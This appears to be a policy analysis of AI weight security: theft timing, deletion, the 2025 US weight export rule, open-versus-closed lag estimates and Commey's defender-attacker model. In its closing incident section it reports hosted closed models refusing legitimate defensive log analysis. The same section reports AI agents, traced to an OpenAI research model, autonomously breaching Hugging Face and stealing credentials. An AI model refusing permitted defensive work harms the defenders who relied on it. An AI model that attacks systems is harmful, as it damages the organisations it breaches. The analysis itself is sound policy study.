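The value of stolen weights depends heavily on when the theft happens. Suppose a developer finishes a model that cost $190 million in compute, and an open-weight model matches it five months later. That gap is slightly longer than the one between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview and Z.ai's release of GLM-5.3. The table compares a theft one month after training with a theft after four months, a month before the open-weight match. In both cases, the thief rents 64 H100s and the model's replacement cost falls by a factor of 6 a year.

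| | Theft after 1 month | Theft after 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| Time before anyone can download a match | 4 months | 1 month |
| Cost of training a match at the time of the theft | $164 million | $105 million |
| Chip rental until the match appears | $512,000 | $128,000 |

The cost of training an equally capable model falls by about a third between the two dates, while the thief's head start falls by three-quarters. When the open-weight model comes out, training one would still cost about $90 million, but nobody would need to, so the replacement cost greatly overstates what the stolen weights are worth.

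The earlier theft is also likely to do more harm. If the model is good at hacking, the developer's partners will have had one month to fix their software instead of four. A thief who expects an open-weight model to match the stolen one within a month may decide that a break-in is not worth the risk. Expensive security is therefore most useful if it is in place before training finishes.

This reasoning is weaker if the open-weight model matches the stolen one only on average. Kimi K3 was close to the best closed models on general tests but far behind them at building exploits. A thief who wanted that skill would still have had good reason to steal one of those closed models on the day K3 came out.

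### Recall and deletion

To recover leaked weights, a developer has to find every copy, and anyone who downloads the file can make more. Courts and takedown requests can remove copies from public websites and sometimes from companies that rent out computers. NTIA, a US government agency that advises on communications policy, points out that large or heavily used models are more likely to run in commercial data centres, where such requests have a better chance of working. They are harder to enforce against small models such as the smallest version of Meta's LLaMA, which could run on a laptop that authorities are unlikely to inspect.

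Even a cooperative owner cannot prove that every copy of a model has been deleted. An inspector can watch someone wipe a disk or destroy a chip, but cannot rule out copies elsewhere. Inspectors cannot check weights against a total, as they can with nuclear material, because the weights from one training run can be copied any number of times.

Barnett explains that developers spread many copies of a model across their chips during training and save numerous intermediate versions, which makes it harder to verify that the model has been deleted. Even if tamper-proof records covered the whole process, someone might still extract the weights from the hardware, and the developer could do so more easily than an outsider. A copy is also easy to hide, since even Kimi K3's 2.8 terabytes would fit on a portable drive. Barnett calls verifiable deletion an unsolved problem.

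Barnett, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, concludes that governments should prevent companies from training catastrophically dangerous models. Once such a model exists, other countries would have to monitor the computers that could run it, even if its owner really had deleted every copy. This argument is strongest for a model that nobody else is close to matching. If other developers can soon train an equivalent, deleting one company's weights would not remove the capability, even if inspectors could confirm the deletion.

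## The 2025 US export rule on model weights

Nobody can recall weights once a copy has escaped, so a government that wants to keep them from an adversary has to act before they leave the country. The United States tried to do this in January 2025 with the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), a rule from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls. Most of the rule concerned chips, but it also added the weights of the most advanced closed models to the list of controlled items, as entry 4E091. *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls*, by the law firm Steptoe, described these as the first export controls on weights. The government dropped the rule before anyone had to comply with it.

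### What 4E091 covered

The entry covered any closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. A developer would have needed a licence to send the model's weights to any other country. The bureau would normally have refused a licence unless the destination was one of 18 close partners, which included Britain, Japan and Taiwan.

Companies headquartered in the United States or one of those 18 places could store weights almost anywhere without a licence if they met certain security requirements, which they had until January 2026 to put in place. This exception did not cover Macau or countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. An American company could therefore have kept its weights in its own data centre in Poland, but would probably not have been allowed to give them to a Polish company. Polish customers could still have used the model through an online service, because the rule put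 no new limits on that.

The control also applied to weights that foreign companies trained on chips made with American technology.

The bureau argued that other countries could often find or work out a model's architecture and code, but could not produce the weights without thousands of advanced chips. It also worried that a single leak could permanently give a terrorist group the model's full abilities.

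The bureau set the threshold at 10²⁶ operations because the weights of models trained with less compute were already in many countries, and foreign developers offered similar models. Government experts expected the next generation, trained with about 10²⁶ operations, to make dangerous activities significantly easier. At the time, the bureau knew of no open-weight model above the threshold. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

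### Counting the operations

The rule counts six operations per weight for each token of training data, two to run the model and four to work out how to adjust it. A model that uses a trillion weights for each token would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 17 trillion tokens. The count includes fine-tuning and other later training, but not data collection.

A developer could have tried to avoid the threshold by distilling a large closed model into a small one and exporting the small one. To prevent this, the rule counted the teacher's compute toward the student's total. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from one other model, the developer had to count the operations spent generating that data. If the other model's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to count its training as well. Suppose a student used 5 × 10²⁴ operations to learn from a closed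 model that had taken 2 × 10²⁶. The student would be over the threshold, although its own training used a fortieth as many operations as its teacher's.

This provision also nominally covered foreign companies that distilled American models on chips made with American technology. But they could have avoided it by publishing the distilled models' weights, as several of the Chinese companies that Anthropic accused of distillation regularly do.

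### The exemptions for open models and their equals

Published weights were exempt because the bureau judged that, for the time being, their benefits to researchers, small companies and people working on defences outweighed the risks. Developers could also train a published model further without making it subject to export controls. The limit was 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations, or a higher figure if open models became strong enough. The rule's introduction gives 2 × 10²⁵, probably by mistake, since the regulation itself has the larger number.

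The bureau also wanted to exempt closed models weaker than the best open one, on the grounds that nobody would bother to divert a model when a better one was free. To apply this, officials or the exporter would first identify the most capable published model, using a combination of common tests. They would then estimate how many operations it would take to train an equally capable model with the most efficient published methods. If that number is N, a closed model trained with C operations needed a licence only if

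C ≥ 10²⁶ and C ≥ N

Under the rule, the licensing threshold N could rise as open models improved, but it should not fall when training methods became more efficient. Otherwise, if the compute needed to match a model fell sixfold a year, an N of 2 × 10²⁶ would drop to about 3 × 10²⁵ after one year. Closed models that could be exported without a licence would then need one again, even though the open model was still available to everyone.

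Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example of how the test would have worked. Anthropic has not published the model's training compute, but LessWrong commenter Vladimir Nesov supposed a figure of 3 × 10²⁶ operations in the discussion under *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). If that figure is right, Fable 5 is above 10²⁶, so the result depends on N.

| Operations needed to match the best open model (N) | Line for closed models | Fable 5, at 3 × 10²⁶ | Further training allowed on an open model |
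|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 10²⁵ | 10²⁶ | Needs a licence | 2.5 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 × 10²⁶ | 2 × 10²⁶ | Needs a licence | 5 × 10²⁵ |
| 4 × 10²⁶ | 4 × 10²⁶ | Free to export under 4E091 | 10²⁶ |

In the last case, Anthropic could have sent the weights to the Polish company. Once N passed 10²⁶, each stronger open-weight release would have exempted more closed models from the rule's controls, so the bureau was in effect judging the value of keeping weights secret by the best substitute anyone could download.

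The test does this imperfectly because it compares compute instead of ability. DeepSeek published the method behind its V3 base model, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Matching V3 could therefore never require more than that, and its release would not have changed the threshold. If another company matched Fable 5 with 8 × 10²⁵ operations and published both the method and the weights, Fable 5 would still need a licence, even though anyone could download an equally capable model.

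Averaging over common tests could cause the opposite mistake. An open model like Moonshot's Kimi K3, which is strong on general tests but weak at building exploits, could raise N enough to lift the export controls on a closed model that is much better at hacking.

### Dropped two days before it applied

The bureau announced on 13 May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies would have had to start complying. According to Steptoe, the Trump administration argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged diplomatic relations. The Biden administration had sorted countries into groups with very different access to chips, so the diplomatic complaint was mainly about the rule as a whole and not about weights.

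A rule that has taken effect stays in the regulations until an agency formally removes it, so the announcement did not itself repeal the rule. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* explains that the bureau planned to publish a formal notice of rescission and later a replacement, but gave no timetable or details for the replacement. The bureau said it would not enforce the rule in the meantime, so developers have had no practical reason to apply for a 4E091 licence.

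### The threshold against the models of 2026

Many later models would have fallen below the rule's threshold. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed on 4 December 2026 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. backslashN reports that this figure included reinforcement learning, citing a clarification on Twitter.

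This is what one would expect as the compute needed to reproduce a capability falls. If it falls threefold a year, which is RAND's figure, a capability that took 10²⁶ operations in January 2025 would take about 1.2 × 10²⁵ by December 2026. If it falls sixfold a year, the same capability would take about 3 × 10²⁴. The rule had no way to lower its threshold in response, though the bureau said it would consider better measures of capability if they became available.

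Kaplan's disclosure does not show that the rule would have missed the most dangerous models. Nesov points out that Kaplan said "most", so Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, could have used more compute. The rule's method of counting compute could also have brought some of the other models under it. Nesov suspects that one of the smaller Claude models learned partly from a version of Mythos. If so, its training compute could have been below 10²⁶ operations by its developer's count but above that by the rule's method.

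Developers are now discussing measures other than compute. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Each laboratory would promise not to pass a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. Loss measures the result of training more directly than compute does. But Kaplan, responding to Pachocki, notes that loss leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, which a control on exporting finished weights would also have to account for.

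### Whether the controls would have gained time

The best argument for controlling weights is that it supports controls on chips, because a country could get a model either by training it on enough chips or by obtaining its weights.

By a rough calculation, training with 10²⁶ operations takes about 7,900 H100 chips for a year. A rival with four times as many chips could repeat the run in three months, so controlling the weights alone would delay it by about that long. If chip controls left the rival with only 2,000 H100s, the run would take almost four years, and the rival would do better to wait for training methods to improve. If the compute needed fell sixfold a year, it could finish in about 20 months by waiting 13 and training for seven. Together, the two controls would then delay the rival by well over a year, unless it could rent chips abroad or get a copy of the model some other way.

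That extra time would disappear if somebody published an equivalent model. A near-substitute for Mythos Preview was free to download within five months of Anthropic's announcement, long before the rival in this example would have finished. The rule also left the online service open, so the rival might shorten the delay by distilling the model through it.

The control would also have changed less than its scope suggests. The bureau acknowledged that developers already kept the weights of their best closed models to themselves, so there were few planned exports to refuse, and a licence requirement would not have stopped theft. The useful part was probably the security requirements for weights stored abroad, which could have made theft harder. The bureau could impose those without deciding which foreign companies may buy a model.

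Chip controls also become weaker when training takes less compute. backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large groups of chips, because a hidden project would need fewer of them. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. If Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and the methods developed in 2026 are three times as efficient, matching it would still take 10²⁶. Chip controls may still delay rivals from reaching the strongest models, but they do little to keep them from slightly weaker ones.

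### The 2026 debate about open-weight models

The 2025 rule aimed to restrict exports of closed American models. By the summer of 2026, officials in Washington were mostly arguing about Chinese open-weight models entering the United States. American companies had started building on these models because they were cheap and nearly as good as American ones. Moonshot's announcement of Kimi K3 in July revived proposals that the administration had considered in 2025 but not adopted.

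The most detailed list of the measures considered comes from 凤凰网科技's *Kimi崛起触发监管升温，美国酝酿封堵中国模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of reporting by Axios. The Commerce Department had considered putting several Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would have required American companies to get a licence to use their technology. It had also circulated a draft rule that would have used its supply-chain powers to restrict Chinese open models. Security agencies had discussed publishing warnings about the laboratories. The White House had considered an executive order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they could guarantee the models' safety and accepted liability for any incidents.

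Officials who feared that too much regulation would hold back innovation had blocked these plans. But some had since left, and the growing strength of Chinese models helped those who wanted restrictions. ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reports that the administration was looking at procurement rules, regulatory pressure and security warnings that could discourage companies without an outright ban.

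Uko (2026), in *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*, points out that a ban on Chinese AI models would be hard to enforce because people can download the weights and run them on their own machines. The same difficulty applies to American open models. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that export controls can still help, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

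Opponents also question who would benefit. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House on AI, warned that the leading closed laboratories were trying to use the government to remove their open competitors. Those laboratories have a commercial interest in a ban, and the United States had few cheap, mature open models that small businesses could use instead. But the AISI and CAISI tests of Kimi K3 had shown that the security concerns had a basis.

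Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that by mid-October the administration had not put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List or adopted a comprehensive policy on distillation. Zhou describes a narrower response that combined procurement bans, support for American open models and technical defences by companies. Anthropic, for example, had stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which distillers could do to extract Claude's reasoning.

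In November, The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reported that the Treasury and the White House science office had discussed a disclosure requirement for companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash. Customers and officials would learn which companies relied on Chinese models, but anyone could still download the weights.

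## Estimating how long withholding delays different actors

Chip controls can delay a rival that has to train its own model, but most people will never train one. They get a withheld capability when someone publishes weights good enough for their purpose, so the usual estimate of the delay is the time open-weight models take to match closed ones.

### Measuring the general lag

Epoch AI combines scores from many benchmarks into a single index of general ability. In October 2025, it used this index to estimate how long open-weight models took to match the scores of the best closed models. The estimated average lag since January 2023 was 3.5 months, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months. The gap sometimes closed completely. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was level with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model, until OpenAI released o1-mini that September.

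Epoch AI repeated the estimate in May 2026 and got four months. This time, for each day from 1 January to 28 May, it took the best open-weight model available and found the last date on which no closed model was significantly better. An open-weight model counted as level with a closed one if it scored higher in at least 5% of random redraws of the benchmark scores. This test is generous to open-weight models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April, scored 151.60, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.45 five months earlier, but K2.6 could count as level because the uncertainty in both scores is several points wide. If Epoch had required a higher score, the average lag would have been six months. Because the method changed, the rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the gap had widened.

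Raschka, who had estimated that DeepSeek's R1 was 130 days behind, published newer figures on 3 December 2026. By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By 3 December the gap had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was 175 days behind at its release on 1 December. Going by the gaps at release, an organisation that cannot use Chinese models waits almost three times as long as one that can.

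### What the averages miss

These figures measure the lag behind models that developers were selling, so they exclude withheld models. Epoch can score only models with enough public test results, and it notes that the leading companies do not always release their best ones. Raschka adds that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with private models. The lag behind a withheld model is therefore usually longer than the lag behind models on sale.

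The estimated lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models* (2026), an analysis on the forum LessWrong, set thresholds on 17 benchmarks, usually every five percentage points, and measured the time between a closed model first passing each threshold and an open-weight model doing so. The lag was four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private ones. On both kinds, it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since.

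Public benchmark questions can end up in training data, and developers can tune their models to do well on them. Clark suspected this of Moonshot's Kimi K3, whose scores were excellent but whose behaviour seemed brittle. The American government's testers also found a longer lag than Epoch did. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports an eight-month lag for a model released in April 2026, when Epoch's average was four months.

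Private tests can overstate the lag. To keep the questions secret, testers often run Chinese models through outside companies, and faults in those companies' software can lower the scores. Developers of closed models may also have seen questions from two of the private benchmarks. The general lag in 2026 was probably between four and eight months, though Lambert (2026) argues in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that a single number doesn't show which abilities the open models have matched. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind by Raschka's count, yet UK AISI and CAISI found it far behind at building exploits.

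A month of lag may also represent a larger gap in capability than it used to. The blogger TheZvi judged in *On Kimi K3* that K3 was at least four months behind and probably six, a shorter lag than that of earlier open models, "but the months are denser now". If closed models improve faster, being six months behind means lacking more capability than it did in 2023.

All of the measurements are retrospective. R1 matched o1-preview after 4.3 months, but OpenAI could not have known that in September 2024, when it was deciding what to disclose. Averages also leave out scores that no open-weight model has reached yet, so they would be slow to show open-weight developers falling behind.

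### Whether the gap will close or widen

Some forecasters expect the lag to disappear. *Prediction* (Dborin, 2026) plotted the lag on one combined benchmark, where it had been shrinking since summer 2024, and extended the line until it reached zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin did not trust the result, because the average lag over 18 benchmarks from the same testing company was flat at just under five months. On coding, open models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most other tests the lag had grown. Raschka measured the gap on the forecast date, using a related index from the same company, and it was still 93 days.

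Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide the history of language models into three eras: early scaling, reasoning, and agents that carry out long tasks. In each era a closed laboratory jumps ahead, and the others work out what it did and copy it. They found that open models took half as long to catch up in each era as in the one before. That trend rests on only two comparisons between eras, and the researchers chose the models and tests for each era. They also measured how long open models took to match the first closed model of an era. Its developer may have released a better model by then, so catching up with the first one sooner does not necessarily shrink the newest model's lead.

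The argument for a widening gap is mostly about compute. In April, Epoch AI considered three ways a company with a tenth of its rivals' compute could keep up. The company could invent better methods, but richer companies can run more experiments and pay researchers more. It could copy the leaders' methods, but even if it learned them on the day of a release, it would need perhaps three months to train a new model, and the leaders would keep improving in the meantime. Distillation looked the most promising, and might let the company match broad capabilities with several times less compute, though probably not ten times less. Epoch added that leading companies may soon be able to speed up their own research with their best models, which would widen the gap even if the difference in compute stayed the same.

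Interconnects also forecast in April that the best open-weight models would soon fall further behind in overall ability. It estimated that an open model would reproduce a closed laboratory's capability 6 to 18 months after the laboratory had it. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) then called it surprising that the closed models' lead had not grown, given how much more compute their developers had. Raschka's figures since then, 95 days for Kimi K3 and 64 for K3.1 Pro, do not show a widening gap. The private tests show one, but only up to the spring.

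### Why cheaper training does not end the lead

Training gets cheaper every year, which lets followers reach capabilities that only the leaders had before (the access effect). Pilz and colleagues report that training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. But cheaper training also gives the leaders better models for the same money (the performance effect), so they move to a new level while followers reach the old one.

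A rough calculation shows how the two effects combine. Suppose a leader trains with G times as much compute as a follower, both use the same methods, and the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of r each year. The follower can match the leader's current model once the compute needed has fallen by a factor of G, which takes

lag in years = ln G / ln r

With G = 10 and r = 6 (Ho and colleagues' central estimate), the lag is about 15 months. A year later, both companies have better models, but the lag is still about 15 months. It shrinks only if the follower's share of compute grows or the methods improve faster.

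Actual lags have been much shorter than this. Epoch guesses that OpenAI trained o1 with about 4 × 10²⁵ operations, ten times its estimate for R1, yet R1 came out 130 days after o1-preview. Improvement at a factor of 6 a year would have made up for less than a twofold difference in that time. Unless the guess about o1 is wrong, something else, such as better methods or training on other models' outputs, must have made up for the remaining fivefold difference.

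Pilz and colleagues note that the leaders' advantage can disappear on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a larger budget barely improves performance on that task and small developers can catch up. The lead grows, however, if large developers increase their spending faster than others. The access effect limits how long withholding a model can protect each capability, while the performance effect keeps producing new capabilities to protect. Pilz and colleagues therefore think governments should use the time between a capability's discovery and its spread to prepare defences.

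### Commey's race between defenders and attackers

An average lag is a poor guide to how long withholding delays any particular actor. Commey therefore treats the arrival of an adequate substitute as a random event, with a separate rate λ for each actor. The rate is the expected number of arrivals per year, so an actor with λ = 2 waits half a year on average. The chance that an actor has a substitute within t years is 1 − e^(−λt).

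An actor may have several routes to a substitute, and because any one of them is enough, their rates add. Suppose a state agency would get a substitute by theft at a rate of 0.2 a year, by distillation at 0.5 and from another developer's open-weight release at 1.5. Its total rate is 2.2 a year, so its average wait is about five and a half months. If the open-weight release were its only route, the average wait would be eight months.

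Commey then considers a developer that gives a model to selected defenders first and publishes the weights after τ (tau) years. The defenders finish deploying their protection at a random time with rate μ (mu). They need to finish before the attacker has a substitute and before the public release, a condition that GPT-2's staged release failed to meet. Calculating the probability that they do so takes four steps.

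1. The chance that the defenders finish in a short interval dt at time t is μe^(−μt) dt.
2. The chance that the attacker still has no substitute at time t is e^(−λt).
3. The two times are independent, so the chance of both is the product, μe^(−(μ+λ)t) dt.
4. Adding these chances from time 0 to τ gives

P = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ+λ)τ))

The leading fraction is the probability that the defenders would finish first if there were no time limit. The term in brackets is the probability that somebody finishes before the window closes.

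Commey's example sets μ at 2.5 a year, so defenders need 4.8 months on average. AISI estimated the lag in hacking ability at four to seven months. If that were the attacker's average wait, λ would be between 1.7 and 3 a year, and the defenders' chances would be as follows.

| Window before public release | Attacker waits 4 months on average | Attacker waits 7 months on average |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 34% | 39% |
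| 6 months | 43% | 52% |
| 12 months | 45% | 58% |
| No limit | 45% | 59% |

Extending the window beyond six months hardly helps in this example, because by then the attacker has often found a substitute. Faster repairs help much more. Defenders who needed only one month on average for repairs would win 80% to 88% of the time with no limit on the window.

Commey warns against treating the lag between two releases as the time an attacker must wait. A state that steals the weights in the first week does not have to wait for the second release, and a criminal group without enough chips may have to wait longer. The value of μ is also an assumption, and the formula describes one typical defender, not the share of the world's computers that have been repaired.

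The constant rate is also unrealistic because it makes an attacker as likely to get a substitute in the first week as in any later week, although a rival needs months to train a model. If the substitute always arrived after exactly four or seven months, defenders with the same μ would finish first 57% or 77% of the time, respectively. The head start probably helps defenders more than the table suggests against an attacker who depends on open-weight releases, and less against one who can steal a model.

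### Who waits longest

Withholding a model delays defenders more than strong attackers whenever the attackers obtain substitutes at a higher rate. Commey's illustrative rates are 0.95 a year for well-resourced attackers, such as state agencies, and 0.70 for ordinary defenders without early access. Casual misusers have few ways to get a substitute themselves, so their rate may be close to zero. The table shows each group's chance of having a substitute after the developer has withheld the model for a year, and how much immediate release would have added to that chance.

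| Actor | Chance after a year of withholding | Added by immediate release |
|---|---|---|
| Strong attackers | 61% | 39 percentage points |
| Ordinary defenders | 50% | 50 percentage points |
| Casual misusers | Near 0% | Nearly 100 percentage points |

In this example, withholding takes away more access from defenders than from strong attackers, and the most from casual misusers. The case for withholding therefore depends heavily on how much harm casual misusers would do. OpenAI found little sign of casual misusers when it withheld GPT-2, but they have more to gain today because of the market for hacking tools.

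The result can reverse if defenders find substitutes much faster than attackers. With rates of 1.5 for defenders and 0.2 for attackers, immediate release would add 82 percentage points to the attackers' chance of access and only 22 to the defenders'. Release can also be dangerous when it mainly gives access to defenders, if the model is much more useful for attack than for defence.

Actors often get their substitutes from the same release, though Commey assumes they get them independently. When Z.ai published GLM-5.3, state agencies, criminals and volunteer maintainers could all download it on the same day. Strong attackers gain an advantage over defenders only through routes that defenders lack, such as theft, and through having more chips and staff to use what they download. If most actors get their substitutes from open-weight releases, the difference between the two rates may be fairly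 small.

### How far the rankings depend on assumptions

Commey also compares four policies by their total benefit to society: controlled access, a defender-first window followed by open weights, immediate open weights with safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. Under the starting assumptions, a defender-first window of 1.72 years has the greatest benefit. But the calculation capped the window at two years, so Commey does not treat that length as a recommendation.

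Nobody has measured most of the inputs, so Commey tried 2,048 combinations of values for 13 of them, including the rates of substitution, the amount of casual misuse, the deterrent effect of safeguards, and the harm from being unable to recall a model. Open weights with safeguards came out best in 43.6% of the combinations, the defender-first window in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted weights in 6.8%.

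The share of input combinations in which each policy was best depends on how wide a range Commey allowed for each input, so it is not the probability that the policy is right. Controlled access was best in 7.7% of combinations when the ranges were narrow and 32.3% when they were wide, compared with 33.4% for safeguarded open weights under the wide ranges.

The assumptions about harm and benefit mattered at least as much as those about delay, so knowing the exact lag would not be enough to choose a policy. Controlled access was the best policy in 25.3% of combinations in the quarter where attackers found substitutes most slowly, and in 12.9% in the quarter where they found them fastest. Its share rose from 2.5% in the lowest quarter for casual misuse to 38.2% in the highest.

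Commey's calculation is more useful as a list of what to measure. Two developers with equally capable models might reasonably make different choices if only one has partners who can repair software quickly. Measuring these factors would require records of how long defenders take to turn access into working protection and how often services refuse legitimate work. Few records of either exist, but in a July 2026 incident at Hugging Face, a service refused legitimate work during an attack.

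### The Hugging Face incident

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how an attacker used a malicious dataset to run code on one of the company's machines, then stole passwords and other credentials and moved through several internal systems over a weekend. AI agents carried out the attack without human direction, and the company's logs contained more than 17,000 events.

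The security team first tried to analyze the logs with leading closed models through their developers' services. The models refused because the logs were full of real attack commands, and their safeguards could not tell a defender from an attacker. The team then ran Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released the month before, on its own servers. The work took hours instead of the usual days, and no stolen credentials left the company's systems. The disclosure did not name the services that refused, but Telkom University's *AI safety regulations in the U.S. could give hackers an edge* (2026) reports that a second post named only Anthropic.

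GLM-5.2 was months behind the best closed models, but it was good enough to replace them for reading logs. For this task, the refusals delayed Hugging Face somewhat at a bad moment, but the open-weight lag caused no further delay. Before June, the company would have had to rely on a weaker open model.

Critics of safeguards quickly took up the case. David Sacks argued that there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle easily (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*). Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, whose business depends on open models, said that defenders need tools that will not refuse to examine malicious code. The company was more careful in its disclosure, saying the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* adds that the US government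 had forced companies to limit their models' hacking abilities as a condition of releasing them, so the refusals partly resulted from official policy.

OpenAI later traced the attack to its own internal tests of models with reduced safeguards, and identified an unreleased research model called IM1 as the main cause. Withholding IM1's weights did not prevent the attack because OpenAI itself was running the model, but publishing them would not have prevented it either.

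The incident is limited evidence about delay. It shows that safeguards on closed models blocked defenders at least once, but not how often this happens. Nobody ran the same logs through a closed model without the safeguards, so it is unclear how GLM-5.2 compared. Hugging Face also had chips and specialists available, which a small hospital under attack would not.

Hugging Face advised other defenders to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an attack begins. For critical services, Commey suggests another option, an emergency mode in which a developer verifies the defenders' identities, lifts the safeguards for one case and records what they do. Defenders could then use a withheld or restricted model without the developer publishing it, though an attacker who stole a defender's login might be able to use it too.
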